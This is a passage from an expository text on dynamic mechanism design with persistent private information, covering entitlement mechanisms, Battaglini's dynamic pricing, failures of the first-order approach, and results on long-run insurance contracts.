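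When k is 0.8, the principal might also want to supply tomorrow's unit after a high report, since she then expects it to be worth 2.6. But this would make a high report more attractive to an agent with a low value. To stop him from misreporting, she would have to raise his chance of getting tomorrow's unit by the same amount, and she expects that unit to be worth only 1.4. The average of the two values is 2, which is below the cost of 2.25, so she would lose by making this change.

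The trouble comes from positive correlation. Guo and Hörner point out that if the value always alternated between high and low, the principal could let the agent choose between the odd rounds and the even rounds. A patient enough agent would choose the rounds in which his value is high, and the principal would do as well as if she could see his values.

### Supplying first and supplying last

With an infinite horizon, the principal needs to know which pairs of promises she can keep. These pairs form a region in the plane, whereas with independent values the possible promises formed a range from never supplying the good to always supplying it. Guo and Hörner find the region's exact shape.

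The principal can ignore the agent's reports and either supply the good for the first m rounds and never again (*frontloading*), or supply nothing for m rounds and the good in every round after that (*backloading*). Every pair of utilities the principal can promise is an average of pairs that these policies produce. An agent with a low value today expects his value to rise, so he prefers late units, while one with a high value expects his to fall. For a given utility promised to the high-value agent, frontloading therefore gives the low-value agent the least possible utility, and backloading gives him the most.

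For example, let the discount factor be 0.9 and scale payoffs as before. Suppose the principal promises 1 to an agent whose value today is 3. The table shows what she can promise him if his value is 1 instead.

| Chance that the value stays the same | Least she can promise | Most she can promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
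| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Both limits fall as persistence rises, because a low value today means low values for longer. As persistence approaches certainty, the gap between the limits also shrinks to zero. An agent whose value never changes doesn't care whether a unit comes early or late, apart from ordinary impatience, so the principal can't use timing to tell the two types apart. The region then becomes a straight line, and a low-value agent always gets a third of what a high-value agent gets.

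If she could see his values, she would choose payoffs outside the region. With k = 0.8, supplying the good exactly when its value is high would give 1.83 to an agent who starts with a high value and 1.17 to one who starts with a low value. If she can't see the values and promises 1.83 to the first, she must promise at least 1.39 to the second.

### A number of units in a row

The best mechanism uses only pairs on the frontloading edge of the region, and each pair corresponds to a number of units. Guo and Hörner describe the mechanism as an *entitlement*, the number of units the agent may claim in a row with no questions asked. If he claims today's unit, the number falls by one. If he passes, the principal adds just enough units at the end of the row to make an agent with a low value indifferent between claiming and passing.

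With the same numbers and k = 0.8, an agent with five units has four left if he claims one today. If he passes, he keeps those four and gets part of another unit, which would come five rounds from now. If his value is 1 today, he expects a full unit then to be worth 1.92, or 1.14 after discounting. Today's unit is worth 1 to him, so 0.88 of the later unit compensates him for passing, and he starts the next round with 4.88 units. An agent with ten units who passes needs about 1.49 extra units because they come later, so his entitlement grows to 10.49. Below about six units, the entitlement shrinks whether he claims or passes.

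The extra units go at the end because a low value today has less effect on expected values further ahead. Without discounting, an agent with one unit would need 0.71 of a unit tomorrow to give up today's, since he expects a unit tomorrow to be worth only 1.4. An agent with ten units would need only about half a unit, added at the end. A distant unit is also more likely to arrive when its value is high, which benefits the principal.

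Once the agent is entitled to more than about 28 units, even getting the good in every later round isn't enough to compensate him for passing. So if he passes, the principal does that and also gives him today's unit with some probability. If he claims, his entitlement still falls by one. As with independent values, he eventually gets the good forever or never again, but when values persist, Guo and Hörner no longer have a formula for the probability of each outcome.

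They also rely on computation for most of their results on how persistence affects the principal's payoff. In an example where the value stays the same nine times in ten, the principal does better, and supplies the good efficiently for longer, if she meets the agent less often, so his value has more time to change between rounds. They prove that a higher cost lowers her payoff, which is easier because the cost doesn't affect the agent's incentives.

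### Why money reverses the pattern

Marco Battaglini solved a similar problem with payments in 2005, for a seller who maximizes profit. *Optimal dynamic contracting* (Battaglini and Lamba, 2019) restates his solution. Suppose a buyer values each unit of quality at 4 or 3, with equal probability at the start, and his value stays the same each period with probability 0.8. Quality q costs the seller q²/2. If she could see his value, she would supply quality equal to it.

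In the first round she supplies 4 to a buyer who reports 4, and only 2 to one who reports 3, as in the one-shot problem. As long as he keeps reporting 3, his quality in round t is

3 − 0.75^(t−1),

which gives 2, 2.25 and 2.44 in the first three rounds and 2.92 in the tenth. As soon as he reports a 4, he gets the efficient quality in every later round, even when his value drops back to 3.

The distortion fades because the seller can charge for future rounds before the buyer knows much about his values in them. A buyer with a value of 4 today is more likely than one with a value of 3 to have a 4 in later rounds, and he earns a rent on that difference in probability. The difference is 60 percentage points in the next round, 36 in the one after, and less than one in the tenth round from now, so lowering quality in a distant round would save the seller almost no rent. With independent values,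 the difference is zero in every later round, so all the distortion occurs in the first.

Without money, the principal can reward an honest low report only by promising future goods, and these promises accumulate until she has to supply goods at the wrong times. Guo and Hörner warn that the contrast with the case where a seller can charge money also depends on the seller wanting profit, since a principal who cared only about efficiency could charge the cost of each unit.

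The distortion does not always fade even when the principal can pay. In *Dynamic Managerial Compensation*, Garrett and Pavan study a risk-averse manager whose ability changes over time. Over his tenure, distortions shrink on average if his risk aversion and the persistence of his ability are small, but grow if both are large enough.

### Keeping the slope instead of the whole list

If the type can be any number in a range, the principal needs an entire curve to record a separate promise for each type. To avoid carrying the curve from round to round, many papers use the *first-order approach*, which deters only very small lies. An agent who slightly misstates his type gets the promise meant for the reported type, plus the error times the *slope*, the rate at which the value of the future plan rises with today's type. So the principal can record just the promise, its slope and the last report.

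*Efficient Allocations in Dynamic Private Information Economies with Persistent Shocks* (Kapicka, 2013) develops this approach for a continuum of types and gives conditions under which it is valid. The slope plays the same role as the threat in Phelan and Fernandes's method, but it controls only what someone gets from a lie very close to the truth, rather than what every possible liar gets.

To see how the slope works, let a buyer's type next round be γ times his type today plus a random shock that doesn't depend on it. If his type is one unit higher today, he expects it to be γ higher in the next round, γ² higher in the one after, and so on. With a payoff of xq minus the price, the one-shot envelope formula had the buyer's utility rise with his type at the rate q. The dynamic version is

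slope of U = q₁ + δγq₂ + δ²γ²q₃ + …,

where the later qualities are averages over what may happen. Battaglini and Lamba credit the general version for continuous types to work by Pavan, Segal and Toikka in 2014, who call the weights 1, γ, γ² the *impulse responses* of later types to today's.

The principal can also keep track of the slope recursively. The promise-keeping condition for the slope is S = γ × the average of (q + δS′), where S is the slope she owes from the next round on, q is the quality in that round, and S′ is the slope she will owe after it.

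The formula gives the seller's best qualities directly. Suppose that buyers' first types are spread evenly from 0 to 1, quality q again costs q²/2, and γ = 0.5. The seller then gives a buyer whose first type is 0.8 a quality 0.2 below his efficient quality in the first round, 0.1 below in the second and 0.05 below in the third. The shortfall depends only on the buyer's first type and the round.

### Small lies, then a big one

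In the one-shot pricing problem, a seller who deters small lies and never lowers quality as the type rises also deters every large lie. This need not hold in repeated problems. Battaglini and Lamba give a simple case with three types and two rounds, and we can put numbers to it.

Let a buyer value quality at 5, 4 or 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. His value stays the same with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to either of the other two with equal probability. The discount factor is 0.9. If the seller deters only lies to the next value down, she finds these qualities:

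| Report in the first round | Quality in the first round | Second-round quality if the value is then 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |

A buyer whose value is 4 in the second round gets much better quality if he reported 3 in the first round than if he reported 4. The seller lowers quality after two reports of 4 to make posing as a 4 in the first round less attractive to a buyer with a value of 5. She has no such reason to lower it after a 3 and then a 4. There she has considered only imitation by a buyer whose first value is 4, and he is no likelier than a true 3 to have a value of 5 in the second round.

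She has overlooked the buyer with a value of 5. He gets about 8.05 over the two rounds if he tells the truth, but about 8.63 if he claims a value of 3 in the first round and tells the truth in the second. Her proposed solution therefore gives him a reason to lie.

Battaglini and Lamba prove that with three or more types, the first-order approach fails for almost every process governing how types change, if the two sides interact often enough. In one of their examples, with a horizon of ten and a discount factor of about 0.9, it already fails when the chance of keeping the same type is 64%. The approach works in the cases that made it popular, including two types, independent types, types that never change, and types that equal a fraction of the previous type plus an independent shock.

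Anyone who uses the first-order approach must therefore test the larger lies after every history. Kapicka does this numerically for an example in which productivity shocks follow a random walk. Battaglini and Lamba point out that with many types and periods, there are too many lies for a computer to test. They suggest considering only contracts whose quality never falls when any report in the history is replaced by a higher one. Such contracts always induce truthful reports, and their average profit approaches the best possible when the two sides are very patient or types are very persistent. The restriction lowers profit if the first-order solution violates it, and otherwise has no effect.

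### A correction

Noah Williams's *Persistent Private Information* (2011), a well-known paper on hidden income, shows how such a shortcut can go wrong. It reported that the best insurance contract makes a person's consumption and utility rise to their upper limits, whereas Thomas and Worrall had found that the person ends in poverty. Bloedel, Krishna and Strulovici (2020), in *Persistent Private Information Revisited*, trace one problem to Williams's assumption that the person could not correct a past misreport, which excluded temporary lies.

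They also show that the contract amounts to giving the agent some wealth and letting him save at the market rate. He reports truthfully because he is managing his own money. But unless his income shocks are permanent, the insurer does better by taxing his savings. The tax lets her spread his risk more evenly, although it makes his promised utility tend to fall. With the best such tax, he ends in poverty if shocks fade quickly enough and becomes ever richer if they fade slowly. Even that contract isn't the best overall when shocks fade, and the three authors do not solve for the best one in Williams's model.

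In 2025 Bloedel, Krishna and Leukhina settled the long-run question for a different class of incomes, in which income takes any finite number of levels and each level can follow any other. The agent can hide income but can't claim more than he has. They prove that under the best contract, his consumption and utility fall without limit, however persistent his income is. Their proof considers every possible lie and again uses a martingale, the cost of raising all the promises in a particular combination. They also show that when high incomes tend to follow high incomes, the insurer can keep any list of promises that rises with income, so long as each promise stays below the agent's upper limit.

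The rest of the contract still has to be computed numerically, and the full solution covers only two income levels. In that solution, average consumption falls faster and inequality grows faster when income is more persistent. The order of good and bad years also matters, unlike when incomes are independent from year to year.

The best contract can be much simpler when the outcome comes only once. In Courty and Li's 2000 model, a buyer has a rough idea of how much he will want a good, signs a contract, and learns its exact value later, as someone booking a flight might. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) proves that if the final values of higher early types are more spread out, the best contract is a single nonrefundable price. This remains true when the seller can also make buyers go through an ordeal, such as waiting in line.
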